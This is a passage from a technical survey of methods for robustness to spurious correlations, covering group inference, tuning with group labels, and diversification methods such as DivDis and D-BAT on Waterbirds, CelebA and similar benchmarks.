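| Selected 10% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The 10% figure happens to suit Waterbirds, because it allows 479 images, about twice the number in the minority groups. If the high-loss cluster contained exactly the 240 minority images and the rest of the selection were drawn at random from the majority, the two groups in each class would be almost equal in size. This can't explain the gain on CMNIST, where only 0.5% of images are in the minority, so at most one in twenty of the selected images could be minority images.

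The method assumes the simplicity bias condition of Fazla and Hashemi's theorem, under which the shortcut outweighs the core feature early in training. Their weights speed up the learning of whichever feature the model learns first, so if that were the core feature, the frozen model would select images with unclear birds to keep.

### Blurring the images after training

The methods so far either prevent memorisation or work around it. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to detect it in a trained network. The idea is that a small disturbance should be more likely to change a prediction memorised for one image than a prediction based on a rule shared by thousands. Kumar blurs each training image and flags it if the network's prediction changes. This takes two predictions per image and doesn't require choosing a stopping point.

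| Waterbirds group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |

The flagged set has a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Kumar then retrained the network, drawing equally often from the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

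False alarms dilute the minority, although Kumar argues that they do little harm because they only add weight to some majority images. At these flag rates, waterbirds would make up about 81% of the images with water backgrounds in the rebalanced data and 24% of those with land backgrounds. The background is a much weaker clue than before, but the network can still benefit from using it, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

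The evidence comes from one run on one dataset. Kumar did not test other blur sizes or compare the method with published methods under the same conditions. The claim that the signal is weaker earlier in training rests on preliminary experiments.

The choice of blur also relies on some knowledge of the shortcut. Kumar chose a blur that removes fine detail but preserves coarse structure and colour, so on Waterbirds it damages the bird more than the background. The prediction for an image could therefore flip because the network was using the bird, even if it had not memorised the image. If the shortcut were a fine texture, the same blur might flip predictions for the majority images instead.

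## How is the first model's stopping point chosen, and does that need group labels?

Engineers usually choose the stopping point by training the first model for several different lengths of time, running the rest of the method from each one, and keeping the length that gives the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The held-out data therefore still needs group labels, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

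### The window for stopping

The first model has to stop training after it learns the shortcut but before it learns the core feature or memorises the minority examples. The table shows the error sets that three idealised models would produce on Waterbirds, and the actual error set that Liu and colleagues obtained at 60 epochs.

| First model | Errors | Precision (errors that are minority images) | Recall (minority images that are errors) |
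|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "landbird" | 1,113 | 5% | 23% |
| Real model at epoch 60 | about 257 | 46% | 49% |
| Uses only the background | 240 | 100% | 100% |
| Fits every training image | 0 | none | 0% |

A network that has barely started training is likely to be close to the first row, because predicting the more common label for every image lowers the loss quickly. Its error set is then the entire rarer class. Upweighting that set balances the labels, but 95% of the waterbirds still have a water background, so the background is as informative about the label as before.

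Liu and colleagues varied the first model's number of training epochs $T$ from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. They attribute the drop to less informative error sets, but they report the contents of the error set only for the chosen $T$, so it is unclear which kind of error lowers accuracy when $T$ is below 40.

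The best number of epochs does not carry over from one dataset to another. Liu and colleagues' best values were 60 on Waterbirds and 1 on CelebA, with the same learning rate. The difference in gradient steps is smaller, about 4,500 against 1,270 at their batch sizes, because CelebA is 34 times larger. Creager and colleagues stopped their Waterbirds reference model after only one epoch.

Liu and colleagues tested a variant of Just Train Twice that updates the error set while training the final model. They first trained the identification model for 50 epochs, then replaced the error set with the final model's mistakes every $K$ epochs.

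| Epochs between updates ($K$) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |

Frequent updates did worse, even with the other settings retuned for each $K$. A plausible reason is that upweighting the minority images soon teaches the model to classify them, so its next mistakes come from other groups.

A related method, CVaR DRO, trains at each step on the fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss. On Waterbirds, this fraction was a fifth of the data. At some points in training, that fifth contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while the fixed error set of Just Train Twice contained 87.5% of them. These figures describe models that are already being corrected, so they are only indirect evidence about an ordinary first model. But they show that the examples with the highest loss at one point in training can be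 a poor guide to which examples will have the highest loss later.

The particular images in the error set seem to matter less than the groups they come from. When Liu and colleagues swapped each image in the set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

### Mislabelled examples

Even a first model stopped at the ideal time cannot distinguish a minority example from a mislabelled majority example. If someone mislabels a landbird on land as a waterbird, a model that uses only the background will predict "landbird" both for that image and for a real waterbird on land, and both predictions will disagree with the labels.

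The table shows what the error set of a background-only model on Waterbirds would contain if a fraction of all training labels were flipped at random. Flipped minority images drop out of the set because their wrong label matches the background.

| Labels flipped | Correctly labelled minority images in the error set | Mislabelled majority images in the error set | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
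| 1% | 238 | 46 | 16% |
| 2% | 235 | 91 | 28% |
| 5% | 228 | 228 | 50% |
| 10% | 216 | 456 | 68% |

Half of the error set is mislabelled when the flipping rate equals the minority share of the data, here 5%. With ten copies of each error, the background would barely predict the label, but the bird would match the label in only 74% of the weighted data, down from 95%. The final model would stop relying on the shortcut, but it would also rely less on the core feature.

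Stopping later should make this worse. Once the network starts to recognise birds, it gets correctly labelled waterbirds on land right, so they leave the error set. Mislabelled images stay until the network memorises them, because their labels conflict with both the bird and the background. A late error set could therefore consist mostly of mislabelled images, and upweighting those would do more harm than training normally.

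### Tuning with group labels

Liu and colleagues chose $T$, the upweighting factor $\lambda$, the learning rate and the weight penalty together, by the final model's worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They tried $T$ of 40, 50 and 60 on Waterbirds and 1 and 2 on the other three datasets. The best settings on the two text datasets were $T=2$ and $\lambda=6$, compared with a $\lambda$ of 50 or 100 on the image datasets. All three values of $T$ tried on Waterbirds fall in the range where the method works, so the search was easier than it would be for an engineer who did not know that range.

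They also repeated the tuning using average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The table gives the resulting models' worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
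| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for the worst group, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Every method tuned for average accuracy scored lower. On these datasets, having group labels for tuning mattered more than using a method designed to infer groups. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually selected a weaker weight penalty and longer training, the conditions under which networks memorise minority examples. Average accuracy is a bad guide because a classifier can reach 95% using only the background.

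The tuning may not need many labels. Liu and colleagues repeated it with smaller validation sets, whose full versions have 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA.

| Size of validation set | Full | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds set is 119 images, and a twentieth is about 60. Accuracy fell by more than ten points with the twentieth. Only about seven of those 60 images would be waterbirds on land, so one extra mistake would change the measured accuracy on that group by about 14 points. A twentieth of the CelebA set is 993 images, and only about eight would be blond men if they were as rare as in the training data. Accuracy still held up on CelebA, perhaps because there were only two values of $T$ to choose between.

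Joshi and colleagues looked at tuning more broadly, training over 5,000 models. For each method and dataset, they drew 16 random combinations of settings, kept the three with the best worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data, and ran each of those three times. The worst combinations reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best ones, so a method that could reach 80% might score 24% or less with bad settings. The drop was larger on datasets with more groups or classes. Methods that were given the training groups were also sensitive to their settings, so the problem was not specific to group inference.

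Careful tuning can also change how good a method looks. On UrbanCars, Joshi and colleagues improved on earlier published results for the same methods by 23% on average and by up to 37%.

Searching for good settings takes about 100 times more computation for group inference than for other methods, because each combination of settings requires inferring the groups and then training a final model on them. Joshi and colleagues propose skipping the final training and instead measuring how accurately each first model sorts the examples in the group-labelled validation set into majority and minority. This accuracy correlated positively with the final model's worst-group accuracy on the three datasets they plotted, although less strongly for SPARE.

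This takes less compute but uses the same labels. It could also fail to detect that the first model has trained for too long, because the model's mistakes could identify the minority well in the validation set even when it makes no mistakes on the training set.

### Is a labelled validation set a modest cost?

Liu and colleagues consider group labels on the validation set a modest requirement, since the standard validation sets are 2 to 10 times smaller than the training sets and a fraction of them may be enough. They also point out that $\lambda=1$ turns Just Train Twice into ERM, so with a large enough validation set the method should do no worse than ERM. Group-labelled validation data therefore protect against a failure of the shortcut-first assumption. If the first model learned the core feature and the inferred groups are wrong, the engineer will see a poor validation score and can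 go back to ordinary training.

Tsirigotis and colleagues objected in 2023 that methods described as working without group labels still depend on them for choosing a model. Liu and colleagues concede part of this, noting that engineers who label a validation set must already know what the shortcut is. Those engineers might do better to train on the labels than to tune with them.

Two existing methods train on the validation group labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network by ERM, freezes it, and refits only the last layer on group-balanced validation images. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the validation labels to train a model that guesses the groups of the training images. Joshi and colleagues compared both with group inference methods that use the same labels only for tuning. SpuCoAnimals is their dataset of birds and dogs, in which background is the shortcut, and SpuCoSun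 is the version whose shortcut is learned more slowly. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Use of validation groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | tuning | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | tuning | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
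| EIIL | tuning | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| SSA | training and tuning | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| DFR | training and tuning | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

DFR beat all three group inference methods on every dataset except Waterbirds, where SPARE was a point ahead. On the other four, DFR led the best of the three by only 1.4 to 2.6 points, but the best was SPARE on some datasets and EIIL on others. Averaged over the five datasets, DFR scored 79.1%, SPARE 76.5%, EIIL 74.4% and Just Train Twice 69.2%. Balancing with the true training groups averaged 79.8%, less than a point above DFR, and used far more labels.

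ERM also did well on the two oldest datasets after careful tuning. Just Train Twice beat it by only about three points on each, compared with 14 and 34 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

These results favour training on the labels when an engineer has a full-sized validation set, but they don't show whether that is still better with only 119 labelled images. DFR would have to fit its last layer with only about 14 waterbirds on land, whereas Just Train Twice would use the labelled images only to choose among a few settings.

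### When the labels also fit the last layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, combine the two approaches. Their method, from August 2026, infers groups without labels and then uses a group-labelled validation set for much more than tuning. It has four steps:

1. Train a network for a few epochs by ERM and compute the average feature vector, or prototype, of each class.
2. Give each training example a margin, its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's, and split the training data in half at the median margin.
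3. Continue training with penalties that discourage the network from behaving differently on the two halves, saving copies along the way.
4. Freeze each copy, fit a new last layer on group-balanced validation data as in DFR, and keep the copy with the best worst-group accuracy on that data.

Wang and colleagues call the premise behind step 2 the "shortcut-first hypothesis". They take a low margin as a sign that an example contradicts the shortcut.

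Splitting at the median avoids one of the problems with stopping times, because the low-margin half can never be empty, but its precision is low. With 5% minority images, as in Waterbirds, even a perfect ranking gives a low-margin half that is only 10% minority. Wang and colleagues report that examples contradicting the shortcut made up 68% of the low-margin group, but that figure appears to describe test images, half of which contradict the shortcut. For the training images they report a balanced accuracy of 0.74, the average of minority and majority accuracy. That implies that about 96% of minority images fell in the low-margin half, close to the best a median split could achieve.

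Their controlled experiments on Waterbirds indicate how much the inferred groups contribute once the validation labels have refitted the last layer.

| Variant of the first three steps | Worst-group accuracy before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the network being trained (standard) | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Losses in place of margins | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Margins from a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |
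| No penalty on differences between halves | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Before refitting, the variants differed by up to 12.2 points, and afterwards by 1.25 points, about the size of the variation between runs. On CivilComments, in a shortened version of the experiment, the gap shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3. The variant without a penalty did as well as the others, although it makes almost no use of the inferred groups. Most of the final accuracy therefore seems to come from the labelled validation data, and how the groups were inferred made little difference.

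The images also need to be new to the network. Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed and refitted its last layer on group-balanced training images, using true group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, and 92.5% when they used validation images instead. The gap was 1.8 points on CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, compared with 56 on Waterbirds. A network can memorise its 56 waterbirds on land, and a last layer fitted to memorised images is unlikely to learn how new ones look.

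A weakness of ProME's step 4 is that it ranks the saved copies by their accuracy on the same images used to fit their last layers, so it may favour copies that fit those images unusually closely.

### Choosing without any group labels

Tuning can avoid group labels by using class labels instead, which every dataset has. FairDropout, for example, uses the accuracy of the worst class. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes an earlier method that upweights the mistakes of a deliberately biased model and selects the model with the smallest difference between classes.

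These scores can rank the wrong model higher. On held-out Waterbirds images with the same mix as the training set, the background-only classifier would get 95% of each class right, while a classifier that recognised 90% of the birds in every group would get 90%. Neither score ranks the second classifier higher, because its accuracy is lower in each class and the difference between classes is zero for both classifiers.

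Worst-class accuracy can mislead even on CelebA, because blond men are only 6% of the blond class. Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classified 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men, or 86.7% of the blond class at the training proportions. A classifier with 85% accuracy in all four groups would score lower.

The official Waterbirds validation set hides this problem because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. A classifier that uses only the background therefore gets just half of each class right. Someone who tunes on that set without looking at group labels still benefits from the group information used to build it. Liu and colleagues count using a balanced validation set as relying on group information.

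Group labels can also enter through borrowed settings. Creager and colleagues reused IRM and Group DRO settings from earlier work where possible, and they acknowledge that the limited validation data used in that work makes their results optimistic.

Another approach is to infer the groups of the validation examples as well. XRM chooses the first-stage settings under which its two networks flip the most training labels when they imitate each other, on the theory that more flips indicate stronger reliance on the shortcut. It can then divide the validation set into groups in the same way as the training set and use those groups to tune the final model. XRM has no stopping point to tune because it infers groups from mistakes on held-out examples.

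The uLA method of Tsirigotis and colleagues trains a simple classifier on the features of a network pretrained without labels and uses the classifier's predictions as guesses at the spurious attribute. It uses these guesses to correct the final model's training and to compute a validation score that weights the inferred groups equally.

Wang and colleagues compiled published worst-group accuracies according to how each method uses group labels. The table gives part of their list.

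| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with Group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 79.0% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% | 82.1% |
| DFR | last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| ProME | last layer and tuning | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
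| Group DRO | training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 83.4% |

XRM has a higher average than every method in Wang and colleagues' list that uses group labels only for tuning, and its average is within a point of DFR's. This is the best evidence here that tuning does not require group labels, although the figures come from separate papers with different training setups. ProME's lead comes mainly from CivilComments, where its variants ended within 0.3 points of each other after refitting, so the lead probably has little to do with how it infers groups.

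On all three datasets, the first model tends to rely on the shortcut. If it relied on the core feature instead, validation on inferred groups would favour a classifier that uses the shortcut. In the CMNIST example with 5% of labels flipped, a first model that has learned shape puts the images with flipped labels into a group of their own. On a validation set divided in the same way, a classifier that uses only shape scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other, while one that uses only colour scores 85% on both. Choosing by the worst inferred group would therefore select the colour classifier, which gets 10% of the test images right. With true group labels on the validation set, the shape classifier would score about 95% in every group and the colour classifier would score zero in the minority groups.

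## What can be done when the training data contain no minority examples?

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the background is fully correlated with the label and both minority groups are empty. A classifier that uses only the background then fits the training data as well as one that recognises birds. Most of the methods for this case date from 2022 and 2023. They usually add unlabelled images in which the bird and background do not always match, train several classifiers that classify those images differently, and then choose among them.

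### Why group inference has nothing to find

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used images like those in the simplicity bias experiments, each joining a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. In the training data, every class A image has a 0 and a car, and every class B image has a 1 and a truck. The object is the core feature and the digit is the shortcut. At least four simple rules label every training image correctly.

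| Rule | 0 and car | 1 and truck | 0 and truck | 1 and car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | A | B | A | B |
| Object only | A | B | B | A |
| B if both tiles suggest B | A | B | A | A |
| B if either tile suggests B | A | B | B | B |

Only the first two kinds of image occur in training, and all four rules agree on them, so reweighting or regrouping the training images cannot change which rules fit.

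An ordinary network learns the digit rule, so its error set is empty by the end of training, and an error set taken earlier would mostly contain badly written digits. Clustering does no better, because every image in class A contains a 0, so any clusters within the class must reflect something else, such as handwriting or the type of car. Even true group labels wouldn't help, because the only groups with images are the two classes, and Group DRO would just balance them.

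Lee and colleagues removed all 240 minority images from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 7.0% for ERM, 26.5% for Just Train Twice and 47.1% for Group DRO, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. The gains over ERM cannot come from upweighting minority images, since none remained, and probably come partly from extra weight on the rarer label.

### Heads that disagree: DivDis

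Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads. Every head has to label the training images correctly. The heads also pay a penalty if their predictions depend on one another on unlabelled "target" images, which come from the setting where the classifier will be used. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $f_i$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\big\|\,p(y)\big).$$

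The first term is the cross-entropy on the labelled training images. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the target images, which is zero only if the predictions are independent. The third compares the mix of labels that a head predicts with an expected mix $p(y)$, usually the one in the training data. Without this term, a head could predict "A" for every target image, and its predictions would then be independent of every other head's.

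Suppose the target images contain the four combinations of digit and object equally often. The mutual information between two heads is then $\log 2$ (about 0.69) if both use the digit, 0.22 if one uses the digit and the other follows the "either tile" rule, and zero if one uses the digit and the other uses the object. No other pair of rules in the table reaches zero. Rewarding disagreement instead would be a weaker test, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the digit head would disagree with it on every image while still using only the digit.

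The engineer then has to choose a head. DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads differ on them, and the engineer labels the top few and keeps the most accurate head. If the label for a 0 with a truck is B, the digit head is wrong and the object head is right. One label was enough on the joined images, compared with about 32 when Lee and colleagues drew the images to label at random. For random labels they also prove a bound. If the best head's error rate is lower than the next best's by $\Delta$, the number of labels that identifies the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

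$$m=\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

With two heads and $\delta=5\%$, this gives 36 labels for a gap of 50 points and 877 for a gap of 10 points.

A person can also choose a head without any target labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions that affect each one. On the joined images, the heat maps showed one head using the digit and the other using the car or truck. DivDis therefore doesn't require the network to learn the shortcut first. It does need one of the heads to use the core feature, and a person to identify that head using labels or heat maps.

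### A second model that contradicts the first: D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train two separate networks in sequence. The network $h_1$ learns by ERM. The network $h_2$ then learns the same labelled images while disagreeing with $h_1$ on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. Its loss, for $N$ training examples, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}(h_2(x),y)+\alpha\sum_{\tilde x}\mathcal{A}(\tilde x)\Big),\qquad \mathcal{A}(\tilde x)=-\log\big(p_1^{A}\,p_2^{B}+p_1^{B}\,p_2^{A}\big),$$

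where $p_1^{A}$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class A for the unlabelled image $\tilde x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two networks would answer differently if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose $h_1$ uses the digit and gives an image of a 1 and a car a 99% chance of being class B. If $h_2$ also gives B 99%, the penalty is 3.9. If it gives A 99%, the penalty is 0.02. For a 0 and a truck, $h_1$ gives A 99%, so the penalty is low if $h_2$ gives B 99%. Only the object rule fits the training images and contradicts $h_1$ on both mismatched combinations.

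Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two binary features that always match the label in training, with unlabelled examples in which the two features never match each other. The theorem assumes that $h_1$ uses one feature and ignores the other completely, which is a form of the shortcut-first assumption. If $h_1$ followed the "either tile" rule instead, $h_2$ would learn the "both tiles" rule. Each would be right on 75% of images if the four combinations were equally common, and neither would rely on the object alone.

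The theorem does not require $h_1$'s feature to be the shortcut. If $h_1$ had learned the object, $h_2$ would learn the digit, and the pair would still contain a good model. But an engineer who always deployed $h_2$ would be assuming that the network learns the shortcut first. Pagliardini and colleagues avoid this assumption by keeping whichever model is more accurate on labelled validation images. On their artificial datasets the shortcut is random in those images, so D-BAT also relies on labelled examples where the features disagree to choose between the models.

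They acknowledge that $h_2$ has another way to lower its loss. If it can easily tell unlabelled images from training images, it can use the digit on the training images and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. Larger networks can do this more easily and needed a smaller $\alpha$, which ranged from 1 down to one millionth in the experiments.

### Results with empty minority groups

The table gives worst-group accuracy for Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which they deleted the minority groups from the training data.

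| Dataset (label and shortcut) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA (open mouth, lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA (attractive, smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA (wavy hair, high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA (heavy make-up, big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis improved on ERM everywhere except on wavy hair, where ERM left the least room for improvement. This comparison favours DivDis because it used the unlabelled validation images and 16 labels. A fairer test also gave the other methods extra labels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels beat both ERM and DFR, which refits the last layer, even when those methods had 128. Most of the gain comes from training the heads to differ, since a plain ensemble of two networks reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds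 even when Lee and colleagues used target labels to choose between its members.

DivDis looks less impressive when the training data include minority groups. On standard CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice tuned with group labels.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three fully correlated datasets, with two sources of unlabelled images.

| Training images | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test setting | D-BAT, unlabelled images from elsewhere |
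|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

In the last column, the unlabelled images pair the digits with other kinds of object, such as frogs or cats instead of cars or trucks. For the coloured digits, the training images show 0 to 4 and the unlabelled images show 5 to 9. ERM scored 27.1% on this version. D-BAT's gain on cars and trucks fell from 23 points to 8 when the unlabelled objects were unfamiliar, so the source of the images seems to matter more when the core feature is harder.

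Real datasets rarely have a known, fully correlated shortcut. Among them, the clearest gain was on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. ERM scored 80.3%, D-BAT 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different one, and DivDis 90.4%. On chest X-rays, DivDis raised the AUC for collapsed lungs without a chest drain only from 0.717 to 0.737, and Lee and colleagues had sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing about drains. On Office-Home, a dataset of household objects, D-BAT's gain of 0.7 points was within the noise.

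### The mix of unlabelled images

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) gives the most detailed critique. It describes the unlabelled data by $r$, the share of images on which the shortcut gives the right label. This share is 1 if the shortcut is still fully correlated with the label, 0.5 if the images are balanced, and 0 if the shortcut gives the wrong label on every image.

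The joined images illustrate why DivDis and D-BAT need different values of $r$. If every unlabelled image is mismatched, a digit head and an object head always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then 0.69, the same as for two identical heads, so the DivDis penalty does not favor the first pair over the second. If the images are balanced, D-BAT also penalizes agreement on a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. These pairings match the training images, so a second head that contradicts $h_1$ on them gets them wrong.

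Benoit and colleagues prove the effect for points in a square, where the true label depends on whether a point is left or right of the centre and the shortcut on whether it is above or below. They assume the first classifier learned the shortcut and ask which straight line the second would choose. They use a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence, to match D-BAT. The percentages are each line's accuracy on points spread evenly over the square.

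| Unlabelled points | D-BAT's second classifier | DivDis's second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All mismatched ($r=0$) | The true rule (100%) | A diagonal line (75%) |
| Balanced ($r=0.5$) | The shortcut reversed (50%) | The true rule (100%) |

On joined images of digits and vehicles, both methods lost up to 30 points of accuracy when $r$ moved away from its best value, and both approached chance as $r$ approached 1. Tuning $\alpha$ or training more classifiers did not recover the lost accuracy. Real networks may do somewhat better than the theory predicts. The unlabelled images in the first D-BAT column above seem to have been balanced, which is D-BAT's worst case, yet accuracy still rose from 50.0% to 73.3% on cars and trucks.

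This explains an earlier dispute. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information the wrong measure of diversity because it treats two classifiers that always disagree as identical, and they reported that it selects the diagonal line on Lee and colleagues' test problem. But they drew unlabelled points only from the mismatched quarters of the square, whereas Lee and colleagues used all four, and each group's measure suits the data that group used.

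An engineer who doesn't know the shortcut cannot measure $r$. For its unlabelled data, DivDis used the balanced Waterbirds validation set, where $r=0.5$, but unlabelled photographs collected in the wild might have $r=0.95$. At that value, a background head and a bird head would have a mutual information of about 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two identical heads, so the penalty would do much less to separate them.

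### The choice of network and the number of models

Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of diverse models isn't guaranteed to include the right one. For $n$ unlabelled images, there can be $2n-1$ classifiers that all fit the training data and do no better than chance, even though any two agree on at most half of the images.

For example, suppose there are four images, each labelled $+$ or $-$. Four of the possible labellings are $++++$, $++--$, $+-+-$ and $+--+$, and swapping $+$ and $-$ in each gives four more. Any two of these eight agree on at most two images. If $++++$ is correct, the other seven form a diverse set in which none labels more than half of the images correctly.

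In practice, DivDis and D-BAT succeed with two models because networks prefer simple rules and the core feature is among the simplest few. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly describe D-BAT as searching the few simplest hypotheses. Assuming that the core feature is among the simplest few is weaker than assuming that shortcuts are learned first, but it is still an assumption about what is easy to learn.

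The outcome therefore depends heavily on the network. On fully correlated Waterbirds and on Office-Home, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best, and no combination was best on both datasets. Adding models did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1% as the number of models rose from two to five, while DivDis's stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and DivDis did worse with 64 heads.

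Benoit and colleagues then showed that changing only the unlabelled data can change which network is best. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two sets of five and used the split as the true label. They also took two wrong labellings of the same images, one that a fully connected network learns readily and one that an 18-layer image network (ResNet18) learns readily. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agree. In the unlabelled images, one wrong labelling was always the reverse of the true label, and the other was unrelated to the true label. The table gives D-BAT's test accuracy.

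| Wrong labelling that always contradicts the truth | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that ResNet18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT works when disagreeing with $h_1$ leads to the correct rule, and that depends on which wrong rule $h_1$ has learned. Changing the architecture changes $h_1$, and can reduce good accuracy to near chance even when the training images stay the same.

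### Methods that need no unlabelled images

An older approach makes the models differ in how they respond to the training images themselves. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) trains a collection of classifiers and penalises pairs whose gradients point the same way. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are two classifiers that read the same features $h$, the penalty is

$$\nabla_h g_1(x)\cdot\nabla_h g_2(x),$$

the product of the directions in which a small change to the features would most affect each classifier's top score. The product is zero when the directions are at right angles, as they would be if one classifier responded only to the digit and the other only to the truck.

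Models with perpendicular gradients can still rely on the same information. On images of digits joined to other digits, Pagliardini and colleagues found that models trained this way either lost accuracy or barely learned the harder digit. Lee and colleagues compared the approach with DivDis on images made of four tiles, each of which predicts the label perfectly. The scores are the best accuracy any model in the collection reached for each tile.

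| Method and image size | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Clothing | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Gradients, 16 models, 16 × 16 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, 16 × 16 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradients, 16 models, 32 × 32 | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, 32 × 32 | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

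The gradient method failed on larger images, at least in Lee and colleagues' own implementation, perhaps because larger images offer many more ways for gradients to differ. On small images, with up to 96 models, it did better than DivDis, even though DivDis was also given unlabelled collages in which the tiles were unrelated. At either size, DivDis did little better than chance on the object tile, the hardest of the four features.

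Someone still has to choose among the models that the gradient method produces. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* notes that validation data from the training distribution cannot show which one to choose, and suggests using a small labelled set from the new setting or having an expert inspect the models.

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, avoid the choice by producing a single model. They train a network, mask the features it relies on, and fine-tune it for one epoch on the masked images. On a joined image, this would hide the digit and force the network to use the truck. They report that the method is effective on Waterbirds and CelebA, among others, without group labels. But it depends on the shortcut-first assumption, because if the network had learned the truck first, the method would mask the truck and the network would then learn the digit.

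### When only one minority group is missing

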